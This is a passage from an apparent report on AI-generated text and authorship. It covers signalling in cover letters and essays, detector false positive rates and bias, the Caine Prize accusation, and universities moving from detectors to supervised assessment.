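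*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that asking whether AI generated a text lets people avoid harder questions about content moderation and which institutions to trust. *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) suggests that the lone academic author was always a fantasy, because scholars assemble their papers from other people's work. Quillette's *Authorship in an Age of Automation* (2026) laments machine-generated prose, but even it values human writing for judgment, accountability and the willingness to stand behind ideas in public. A reader could look for these qualities without knowing who chose the words.

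### Checking a proof and checking an article

Mathematicians can already verify some texts without considering their origin. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months. But it is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

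A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, some of them by outside programmers working in different languages, had accepted the proof.

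The checks on a formal proof don't depend on who or what wrote it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland used an AI tool to run the checks, but that doesn't matter much because anyone can rerun them.

The certificate doesn't settle who deserves credit. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author, and one of the company's researchers objected to singling out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether people or AI make the discoveries. That leaves open how to judge the people. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating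 mathematical merit*, would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for what remains. This rule can be applied without knowing who did which part, though Guo still wants authors to disclose how they used AI. But the rule is harsh, because a mathematician who spent a month on a lemma would get no credit for it if a model could have proved it, and the credit for a paper could shrink with each new model.

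Very little ordinary prose can be checked by a program like Lean. A computer can check a formal proof because every term has a fixed definition and every step follows a fixed rule. A reader of a newspaper report on a hospital closure can look up the budget figures and call the people quoted, but must use judgment to decide whether mismanagement caused the closure or whether the reporter left out something important. Even checking the claims that can be looked up is slow. At 10 minutes per claim, an article with 30 such claims would take five hours to check.

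Knowing the origin would help that reader decide which articles to spend the five hours on. In the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, articles that a detector labelled AI-generated contained false claims far more often than those it labelled human. Origin was therefore only an indirect sign of accuracy, but it was a fairly good one and took little effort to check.

### What a cover letter used to show

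Employers read cover letters partly for signs of effort. This can work because, as the economist Michael Spence explained in 1973, a difficult action is informative if it is easier for some people than for others.

Suppose a tailored letter takes a keen applicant one hour, because she already knows the firm, and takes an indifferent applicant four. Each would spend up to two hours to get a reply, so only keen applicants write. If 20 out of 100 possible applicants are keen, the employer receives 20 letters, all from keen people. This works even if the letters contain nothing useful, as long as writing one takes keen applicants less time than they would give up for a reply and takes indifferent applicants more.

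With a chatbot, the letter takes either applicant five minutes. Everybody gains nearly two hours by writing, so the employer receives 100 letters. Each has a 20% chance of coming from a keen applicant, but the employer knew those odds already and learns nothing about keenness from receiving a letter. If employers could identify the AI-written letters, a letter written without AI would still be a good sign. When they can't, a keen applicant who spends the hour anyway can't show that they did.

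Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a site where workers compete for small jobs by sending a short letter and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score how closely each letter fitted the job post, then estimated how much employers valued that fit. Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. In 2024, the equivalent reduction was only $14.85. The average bid was about $150 before ChatGPT and slightly less afterwards.

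The site also records how long each applicant spent between opening the job post and applying, which employers can't see. Before ChatGPT, the average was a minute and a half. The same worker produced a better-tailored letter when she spent longer on it, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes the letter. Letters made with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and the ones that took longest scored lowest. In 2024, time spent on the application still predicted good work, but a well-tailored letter no longer did.

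To estimate what happens when letters carry no information, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the earlier data and removed the letters from the model. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Lower wages made up for weaker workers, so employers were hardly affected and good applicants bore most of the loss. The simulation is an extreme case, because employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight.

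In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same tool using more than 5 million letters for other jobs on the site. They measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's response fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers can't tell the two kinds apart. Most workers sent the tool's drafts with little or no editing, but more editing still seems to have helped. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer on it, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for such letters.

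A site can also give workers a reason to apply selectively again, without asking who wrote the letter. Freelancer.com allowed free members only six bids a month, so a worker would do well to save them for the jobs she wanted most. But she could buy a hundred a month for about nine dollars. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematics hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination and less on papers alone. Talks and oral exchanges are harder to hand to a chatbot, but they take up the committee's time as well as the applicant's.

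### Essays under suspicion

University applicants are also supposed to show ability and motivation in writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had written their five essays themselves, and from 2023 the statement expressly ruled out generative AI. GPTZero nevertheless classified at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants in 2025, compared with almost none before ChatGPT.

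The essays improved after 2022, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants gained the most. But in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. After the researchers adjusted for about 400 recorded differences between applicants, 1.5 points of that gap remained. When they compared essays of equal quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points, because the AI essays' higher average quality had hidden part of it. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays on average, so their total penalty was about 3.5 points, or 6 at equal quality. Unrecorded differences between applicants could explain part of this.

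The program didn't use a detector, so any penalty for AI use must have come from readers' own suspicions. To test this, the researchers asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written, and to guess each one's origin. The officers' guesses had an AUROC of 0.70 against GPTZero's labels, which is better than chance but far from reliable. About a third of the essays they suspected of being AI-written were labeled human-written.

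Among essays of equal measured quality, those an officer thought "very likely AI" scored about 0.6 points lower on a six-point scale than those that seemed "very likely human". GPTZero's label made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for suspicion and quality. The officers may have been reacting to flaws that the quality measure missed, but applicants appear to have lost marks for seeming to use AI, whether or not they had.

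### Readers who care who is speaking

Readers of fiction also mark AI writing down, even though they have no rule to enforce, as the admissions officers did. A 2026 study by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, cited by Isley and colleagues, found that people persistently devalue creative writing when they learn that AI generated it. If readers can't identify AI text themselves, this penalty falls only on writers who admit to using AI, which gives other writers who use it a reason not to disclose it.

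In the letter *The ghost in the machine* (March 2026), the editor of Scientific American tells readers that an AI assembled the text from dictated thoughts, and expects many of them, and many of the magazine's staff, to find this jarring. "It provided the form; I provided the soul," the editor writes. Readers who accept this think that sincerity depends on who had the thoughts, while those who object may feel that finding the words is part of having the thoughts.

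People disagree about personal letters in the same way. Friends often send cards with verses by strangers, and this deceives nobody, because the recipient knows that the sender only chose and signed the card. But a page of memories and reflections in a condolence letter implies that they are the sender's own. If a chatbot supplied them, the recipient believes something false about her friend, even if every sentence is apt. She can't discover this from the letter, but she could ask him or see whether he visits.

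Testimony depends on its source because a witness reports what she observed. "The brake light was out" is evidence if it comes from someone who saw the car, which a language model did not. A witness who has AI tidy her statement and then checks every detail is still reporting what she saw. But if the model fills gaps in a witness's memory and he signs the draft, he is vouching for details he doesn't remember. The two statements could read exactly alike, so the way to tell them apart is to question the witnesses about something the statements leave out.

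Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television that he had not written his autobiography himself, because he had used AI. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, rejects this test and defines an author as the person who can answer for a text. In his view, AI does harm only when it weakens people's ability to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the work. This definition fits an autobiography quite well, since readers mostly want to know whether the events happened and whether the subject stands by the account. It fits the condolence letter less well, because the recipient might still feel cheated even if the friend could answer for every word.

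The argument that origin is only a proxy for other qualities is weakest when readers are judging sincerity, because some of them want to know how the text came about for its own sake.

### Making the publisher answer for the text

Responsibility is easier to separate from authorship. Under this proposal, whoever publishes a text answers for it, no matter who or what drafted it. Publishers would then have a reason to check their texts, and readers would know where to complain. Parts of this already exist, such as the EU AI Act's exemption for text under editorial responsibility. Most academic publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, as *Authorship in the AI Age* explains. A company can take some responsibility. For example, OpenAI could correct or withdraw a paper that carries only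 its name, but a reader puzzled by one step of the argument would still need a person to ask.

A publisher's incentive to check an article depends on the damages it expects to pay for errors. Suppose careful checking costs $200 per article, and an unchecked article has a 5% chance of containing a false claim that leads to $10,000 in damages. The expected loss is $500, so checking is cheaper. If only one in ten of the people harmed can find the publisher and bring a case, the expected loss drops to $50, and publishing unchecked is cheaper.

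The proposal fails for anonymous and foreign publishers because nobody can sue an unknown website owner, and a court order does little against a company with no assets in the country. A law requiring every text to have a named publisher would help identify anonymous publishers, but it would also expose dissidents and whistleblowers. Newspapers have long protected such sources by having an editor who knows the source vouch for the story and take the blame if it is wrong, but this requires a newspaper willing to do so. Many harms are also too small or too widely spread for anyone to sue over, such as a slightly misleading product review that a thousand people read.

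### When checking costs more than writing

Direct checks take time, and AI has made text much easier to produce than to check. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, points out that many institutions rely on evidence that used to be hard to fake. Now that faking it is easy, they need more resources to establish the same facts, a burden Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". People without those resources may believe any convincing fabrication, or dismiss true evidence along with the false.

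They may also fall back on sources they already know. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per coding job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to about 17, by Galdin and Silbert's estimate. Employers also gave more weight to an applicant's record on the site. Before ChatGPT, a reputation one standard deviation higher was worth as much as lowering a bid by $28, and by 2024 this had risen to $46. Cui and colleagues found the same shift after the letter-writing tool launched, with the correlation between reputation and responses from employers rising by 22%.

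A good letter used to be one of the few ways for a worker with no record on the site to stand out. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift may favor established workers over newcomers. Neither study shows that newcomers won fewer jobs as a result, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first five months.

Academic publishing has a similar problem. Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) is part of a blog series on what happens when AI makes papers easier to produce but no easier to referee. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. The disclosures would help referees decide where to look hardest, but if nobody can verify them, this depends on authors being honest.

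An editor with enough referees for 100 papers may receive 300. If she sends out the 100 by authors she has heard of, a paper by an unknown author is rejected however good it is, and its author stays unknown. She could set aside 20 places for papers drawn at random from the other 200, which would give each of them a one-in-ten chance of being read. An unknown mathematician with a proof in Lean is better off, because the checker takes no longer to verify a stranger's proof than a famous colleague's. But someone still has to decide whether the theorem is worth publishing, so the paper must still compete for a referee.

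## How often detectors accuse the innocent

Most institutions still care whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and many use detectors to enforce their rules on AI use. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. People who think attribution can remain reliable would accept a good detector's result as evidence against a particular writer. Those who want to certify the writing would ask for drafts or a witness instead, and those who would stop relying on origin see nothing to investigate. How much weight a detector's result deserves depends largely on how many of the flagged writers are innocent.

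### What a flag is worth

Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 essays are AI text. The detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. If half the essays are AI text, the same detector flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and 95% of its flags are right. A teacher therefore can't judge how likely a flag is to be right without some idea of the base rate, the share of essays that are AI text.

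Many detectors report a percentage, which is hard to interpret. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be the share of sentences that look machine-made, a similarity score, or a raw output rescaled to look like a probability. In September 2025, a teacher in Maryland sent a 17-year-old a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). Taken literally, that figure means she probably did not use AI.

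Even a low error rate adds up over many essays. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which many schools use, puts its false positive rate below 1% per document and below 4% per sentence. At 1% per document, a student who hands in 40 essays they wrote themselves has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are random. If the errors depend on writing style instead, the detector will flag a few students repeatedly and most of their classmates never.

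If the hypothesis is true, a flag is much weaker evidence that a writer used AI. Suppose the total variation distance between human and AI essays is 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a school accepts a false positive rate of 1%. A detector's true and false positive rates can't differ by more than that distance, so it catches at most 6% of AI essays. If 2,000 of 10,000 essays are AI text, the detector correctly flags at most 120, misses at least 1,880, and wrongly flags about 80 human essays.

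The figure of 120 is based on the assumption that the difference between human and AI writing is concentrated in a few giveaway essays. Suppose instead that the detector's scores for human and AI essays form two bell curves of equal width that almost coincide. With the same distance of 0.05 and the same false positive rate, the detector catches only 1.4% of AI essays. It then flags 28 writers who used AI and 80 who didn't. That means 26% of the flagged essays are AI text, not much better than the 20% a school would get by picking essays at random.

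### Errors by writer and by detector

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) is still the best-known evidence of bias. It reports an average false positive rate of 61.3% for seven detectors tested on 91 essays by non-native writers. According to Schnell, 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%, even though an AI had now helped write them. These figures describe the detectors of 2023, and Jiang and colleagues' purpose-built detectors showed no bias, which suggests that bias isn't inherent in detection.

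More recent tests find a smaller and less consistent bias. *Is AI Text Detection Biased?* (Stowe, 2026) reports tests of 16 publicly available detectors on about 41,700 student essays labelled by gender, race, economic status and whether the writer was still learning English. Only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and attribute showed an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Most detectors flagged English learners more often, usually by a small margin. But among English learners, seven detectors disproportionately flagged non-white students, while only one disproportionately flagged white students. More accurate detectors tended to be fairer. Stowe works for Pindrop, which sells detection of AI fakes.

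Some of these gaps may come from the conditions under which people write. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, argues that if tightly regulated writing looks more machine-like, detectors will seem biased against a group that mostly writes under such conditions.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared each of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with its professionally edited version, so author and content stayed the same. The manuscripts came from the records of an editing company that employs one of the three authors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. For six of the 13, editing shifted scores too little to matter in practice.

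Commercial products vary nearly as much. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a test by Seth Layton, Patrick Traynor and colleagues, presented at a leading computer security symposium in May 2026. They gave the five most popular commercial detectors about 6,000 security papers from before ChatGPT and AI-written clones of them. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 68.6% of the human-written papers and missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the AI-written ones. Two of the five did well until the researchers told the AI to use more complex vocabulary. Traynor said, "We really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions."

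### Writers who let an AI polish their prose

Many writers now use AI within the rules, and even the best detectors often flag their work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash polished each abstract, polished it again with access to the full article, and wrote a new one from the article alone. The researchers then ran everything through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. The table shows the share each detector flagged.

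| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals from 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–2015 abstracts, polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025 abstracts, polished by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New AI abstracts of 2023–2025 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–2025, humanized | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The flags on recent original abstracts aren't confirmed errors, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology ones. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, but theological prose alone doesn't seem to be enough to trigger the detector, since it flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015. Either theologians now use AI more than chemists do, or their style has become more like that of chatbots.

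Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest writer who has an AI edit the text runs a higher risk of punishment than a cheater who uses a humanizer. That conclusion depends on what the rules allow. They asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar and which some universities would forbid. They also tested abstracts rather than student essays and didn't check whether the humanized versions still made scientific sense.

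Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested lighter editing. Several scientific conferences let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write one. The researchers had models polish reviews from 2017 or earlier, with instructions to preserve the content. On the harder of their two test sets, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. Pangram flagged none of the untouched reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. These rates are far below Karr and colleagues' because the models changed less and because the researchers didn't count the label "mixed" as an accusation.

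A 3.1% error rate is still high for a large conference. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If a third of them had been drafts polished with AI, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 775 of them. A complete ban on AI would make these flags correct, since polishing a review would break the rule. But Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "human", so most of these violations would go unnoticed.

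Saha and colleagues also used Undetectable AI but got a very different result from Karr and colleagues. Pangram labelled 92.8% of the humanized AI reviews "AI" or "mixed", and GPTZero labelled 86.7% "AI". The two tests used different texts, settings and software versions, so neither result is a safe guide to how the next version of either product will perform.

Humanizers can also harm innocent writers. According to *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), some students fear being falsely accused so much that they add typos, simplify their prose or run their own work through a humanizer. In Saha and colleagues' test, humanizing the permitted, polished reviews raised the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3% to 65.6%.

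### Accused writers outside schools

Editors now use detectors to screen submissions. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say a detector falsely flagged them and who don't know why. Some fear losing work or their reputation before they can prove the detector wrong. An editor can also reject a piece without giving a reason, so the writer may never learn of the flag.

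Even an accused writer who knows about the flag may have no fixed result to contest. Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* quotes James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal, who reran Pangram on three of the newspaper's opinion pieces that a paper from the company had identified as AI-generated. The researchers' database labelled one piece "AI" and two "mixed". On the rerun, the "AI" piece scored 44% AI, while one "mixed" piece came out as fully human and the other as fully AI. The writer of the piece that scored 44% said he didn't use AI. The results may have changed because the detector was updated, which Epoch AI points out can happen without notice.

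Suspicions of AI use are sometimes partly right. After readers questioned the origin of a guest column, the Financial Times added a note and conceded that AI had been used to shorten the piece, according to *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*.

The Caine Prize case was still open when Visokay and colleagues described it, but has since ended in favor of the Zimbabwean writer, Simbarashe Kundizeza. According to The Atlantic, the detector Pangram had flagged all of his story, "The Blue Fighter", except a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza said he had drawn the story from his own family's life. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the case led some people to ask whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors.

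During a month-long review, the trustees interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of the drafts. The Caine Prize's *Press* page lists four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of work, and says the story developed between April and June 2025 in correspondence with the poet who inspired it. The trustees found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and confirmed the award on November 11. From 2027, publishers and shortlisted writers must sign a declaration about AI, and the prize will publish its process for handling accusations.

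Drafts and interviews can't rule out every kind of hidden help. But if the trustees are right, Pangram labelled an entire human-written story as AI text. Pangram's published false positive rate, which Saha and colleagues cite, is about one in 10,000. At that rate, checking 30,000 human-written stories would produce about three false flags, and a false flag on a prizewinner is the most likely to become news.

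### The case for using a flag to start an inquiry

Defenders of detection say that the worst results come from old or weak detectors, or from text written or edited with some help from AI. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, complained to the Columbia Journalism Review that people distrust the product because so many earlier detectors were bad. The best current detectors do have very low false positive rates on unedited human text. Pangram, for example, wrongly flagged 0.02% of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 abstracts.

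False positive rates depend on the detector and on how a school reads its labels. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages. Sixteen of them were fiction, about a tenth of all the human fiction in the test. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero very rarely gave its "AI" label to admissions essays from before ChatGPT. The false positive rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence.

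The next table shows how much the false positive rate matters for a detector that catches 65% of AI text. That is roughly Pangram's rate on Nakajima and Mizuno's AI-rewritten abstracts, where it missed 26.5% to 45.2%, depending on the field.

| False positive rate | Share of flags that are right if 1% is AI text | If 20% is AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Pangram's rate on the 5,000 abstracts) | 97% | 99.9% |
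| 0.11% (upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that rate) | 86% | 99% |
| 1% (Turnitin's stated maximum) | 40% | 94% |
| 5% (Schnell's example) | 12% | 76% |
| 15% (if all of Pangram's flags on Karr and colleagues' recent abstracts were mistakes) | 4% | 52% |

At the rates in the first two rows, a flag is strong evidence that a writer broke the rules if all AI use was banned. If AI-written text could not be reliably attributed, a cautious company could still keep its false positive rate at 0.02%, but its detector would miss nearly all AI-written text. In the bell-curve example above, it would flag about one guilty writer and two innocent ones in 10,000 essays. Heavy overlap between human and AI writing leads to many false accusations only when the school or the company insists on catching more of the AI-written text.

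Defenders also argue that a flag can start an inquiry without deciding it. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends training and responsible use rather than a ban, and says institutions should agree on a policy so that instructors don't each invent their own. It also warns that detectors do poorly on short answers and on essays that a person and an AI wrote together.

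Whether this is fair depends partly on what else the school could do with the time. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, suppose 2,000 are AI text and the distance is 0.05. If the school interviews the 200 writers flagged by the best possible detector, up to 120 will be guilty, compared with about 40 if it picks 200 writers at random. In the bell-curve version, the detector flags 108 writers, 28 of them guilty, while a random 108 would include about 22 guilty writers. Random interviews accuse nobody, but flagging would put 80 innocent writers under suspicion to find about six more guilty ones.

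An inquiry that begins with a flag may also be biased. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2024 study in which the label "AI" swayed readers' judgments more than the text did. An investigator who has seen a score of 98% may therefore read ordinary drafts as suspicious. A second reader who doesn't know the score could examine the drafts separately, but even a fair inquiry takes up an innocent writer's time and causes worry.

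### The measurement that would settle it

The dispute is mostly about the false positive rate on what people write today. Nearly all the evidence for very low rates comes from texts written before ChatGPT. Saha and colleagues warn that the detectors' makers may have trained on some of those texts, which would make the measured rates too low. People have also begun to write more like chatbots since ChatGPT's release. The flag rates of 9 to 15% that Karr and colleagues found for recent abstracts don't settle the dispute, because the flags could be mostly correct or mostly mistaken.

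To measure the false positive rate on new writing, researchers could ask people from several groups, such as second-language students and professional writers, to write under supervision without AI, and then run each detector on the results. If a detector flags none of 3,000 texts from a group, its false positive rate for that group is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Testing four groups this way would take 12,000 texts. If each person wrote several pieces under different conditions, some free and some tightly regulated, the researchers could also see whether the errors fall on the same few writers and whether the writer or the assignment causes them.

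A second round should allow exactly the help that a given policy permits, such as grammar correction, and record every change. If a detector flagged at most one in a thousand texts in every group in both rounds, a school could reasonably use it to decide whom to interview. If the rate for some group were near 15%, almost half of that group's flagged writers would be innocent, even if AI wrote a fifth of the group's essays.

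## Whether schools can assess learning without knowing who wrote the essay

A school that can't rely on a detector can still change what it asks students to do. Many universities have shifted some of their trust from essays written at home to work that students do in front of staff. What they lose depends on what the take-home essay was for.

### What a take-home essay used to show

A good essay on the causes of the First World War was evidence that the student knew the events and could build an argument from them. Writing it also gave the student practice. If nobody can tell who wrote the essay, a teacher can no longer infer the student's knowledge or reasoning from it. A student who does write it still gets the practice, but one who only wants the mark can easily skip the writing.

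Suppose 30 of 100 students couldn't meet the standard on their own, and 15 of those 30 hand in AI essays that pass. Then 85 students pass, and 15 of them, or about 18%, haven't learned the material.

Markers seldom notice AI-written exam answers. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers for 33 invented students to take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules at a British university. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to spot 94% of the AI submissions. On average, these submissions scored about half a grade class higher than the real students' work. The test covered one department in 2023, and models have improved since.

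Nobody knows how many students use AI to cheat. In a Cornell study of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, 9% admitted doing so (cited in Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*). But the data date from spring 2024, when AI essays were often shallow and full of errors (Kumar, 2026, *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It*). Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6% of the Australian work it checked between October 2025 and April 2026, and it found that AI had written more than four-fifths of the text in 10% of submissions (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). Turnitin's figures come from a detector, and some of the use was probably allowed.

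### Universities that have dropped their detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Vanderbilt estimated that the tool could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that the detector labelled human writing as 100% AI more than once in the university's own tests.

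Washington State University followed in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, told instructors that the tool had checked 148,547 pieces of work in one term, so even a 1% error rate could mean about 1,485 false flags. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Some of those students may have cheated, but the boards had no way to tell.

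Several universities later left Turnitin more over its use of student work than over detection errors. University of Southampton's *Turnitin* says the company planned new terms that would let it train AI services on student work, and Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) also cites new contract terms. Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (2026) reports similar concerns at Newcastle, but the University of Westminster cited the risk of false positives instead. Turnitin replies that it trains only a classifier to recognize AI text, not a model that writes. In Times Higher Education's *Turnitin chief* (2026), the company's chief executive, Chris Caren, admits that it explained the changes badly but says that some universities short of money are using them as an excuse.

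| University | What it is dropping | When | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | AI detector | August 2023 | False positives |
| Waterloo | AI detector | September 2025 | Unreliability, bias against second-language writers, cost |
| Curtin (Australia) | AI detector | January 2026 | Trust, clarity and better assessment |
| Washington State | AI detector | February 2026 | False positives, distress, students can't see the result |
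| Arcadia (United States) | AI detector | June 2026 | Contract terms |
| Southampton | All Turnitin services | End of 2026–27 | Use of student work to train AI |
| Newcastle | All Turnitin services | End of 2026–27 | Use of staff and student data for AI |
| Westminster | All Turnitin services | July 2027 | Several confusing systems, little value against AI, false positives |

The University of Melbourne has kept its detector. In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, it argues that much of the criticism of detectors is about poor free tools and wrongly assumes that a high score leads automatically to an accusation.

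### Australia's rules and Sydney's two lanes

Australia has gone furthest in planning for assessment without AI detection. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* as guidance for the country's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA). They call it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. A university can therefore allow AI in a task, design the task so that AI doesn't matter, or supervise the student. They add that allowing any AI use usually means allowing it for the whole task, since nobody can check where the student stopped using it.

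The guidance describes two ways to arrange supervised or otherwise secure tasks, which can be combined. A university can put at least one secure task in every unit and make it a condition of passing. This is quick to introduce, but a three-year degree with 24 units needs at least 24 such tasks, and each lecturer has to know how to secure one. Alternatively, the university can plan fewer secure tasks across the whole degree. This takes less supervision but more coordination, and it suits nursing better than a degree in which students choose most of their units. The guidance isn't binding, but the national standards already require universities to confirm that students have learned what the degree promises. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025) reports that TEQSA planned to move towards regulating the matter in 2026.

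The University of Sydney adopted a strict two-lane system for assessment in the second semester of 2025. Its *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* classifies every assessment as "secure" or "open". Secure tasks take place in person under supervision, and students may use AI only if the coordinator permits it. In open tasks, lecturers can't forbid AI, but students must acknowledge using it. Essays, reports and even honours theses are open, while a live question session about an essay counts as secure.

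A final written exam at Sydney carries between 30% and 60% of a unit's marks, so open work can still make up much of the grade. Some units may have only open tasks if students prove the same skills elsewhere in the degree. The university expects the change to take two or three years and is starting with final-year courses.

Other universities have adapted the scheme. Curtin University lets staff prohibit AI only in supervised tasks. Australian Catholic University's *Core principles* accepts online tasks and supervision by software as secure, though Sydney's in-person rule would exclude them.

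In November 2026 England's regulator, the Office for Students, took a similar position in *Making AI work for students* (2026), which draws on conversations with over 300 students and staff from more than 120 institutions. It finds that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard, and that universities usually can't establish whether a student followed the rules. It concludes that tasks designed to keep AI out "will often be the most effective". Fleming and Harrison-Graves, two officials from the organizations behind the research, call the University of Bath's two lanes a good example in *Making AI work for students* (2026). They also say that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. However, EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that universities could face sanctions if their assessments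 fall short of the regulator's requirements.

### Supervised writing

Writing in an exam hall gives the strongest evidence of authorship and protects honest students, including second-language writers, from an AI detector's mistakes. It also takes little staff time. If one invigilator can watch 50 students, a two-hour exam for 300 takes 12 staff hours, not counting marking.

Someone has to actually supervise the students, though. One of Kumar's students, sitting at the back of a lecture hall during an in-class assessment, saw many of the others using ChatGPT on their phones.

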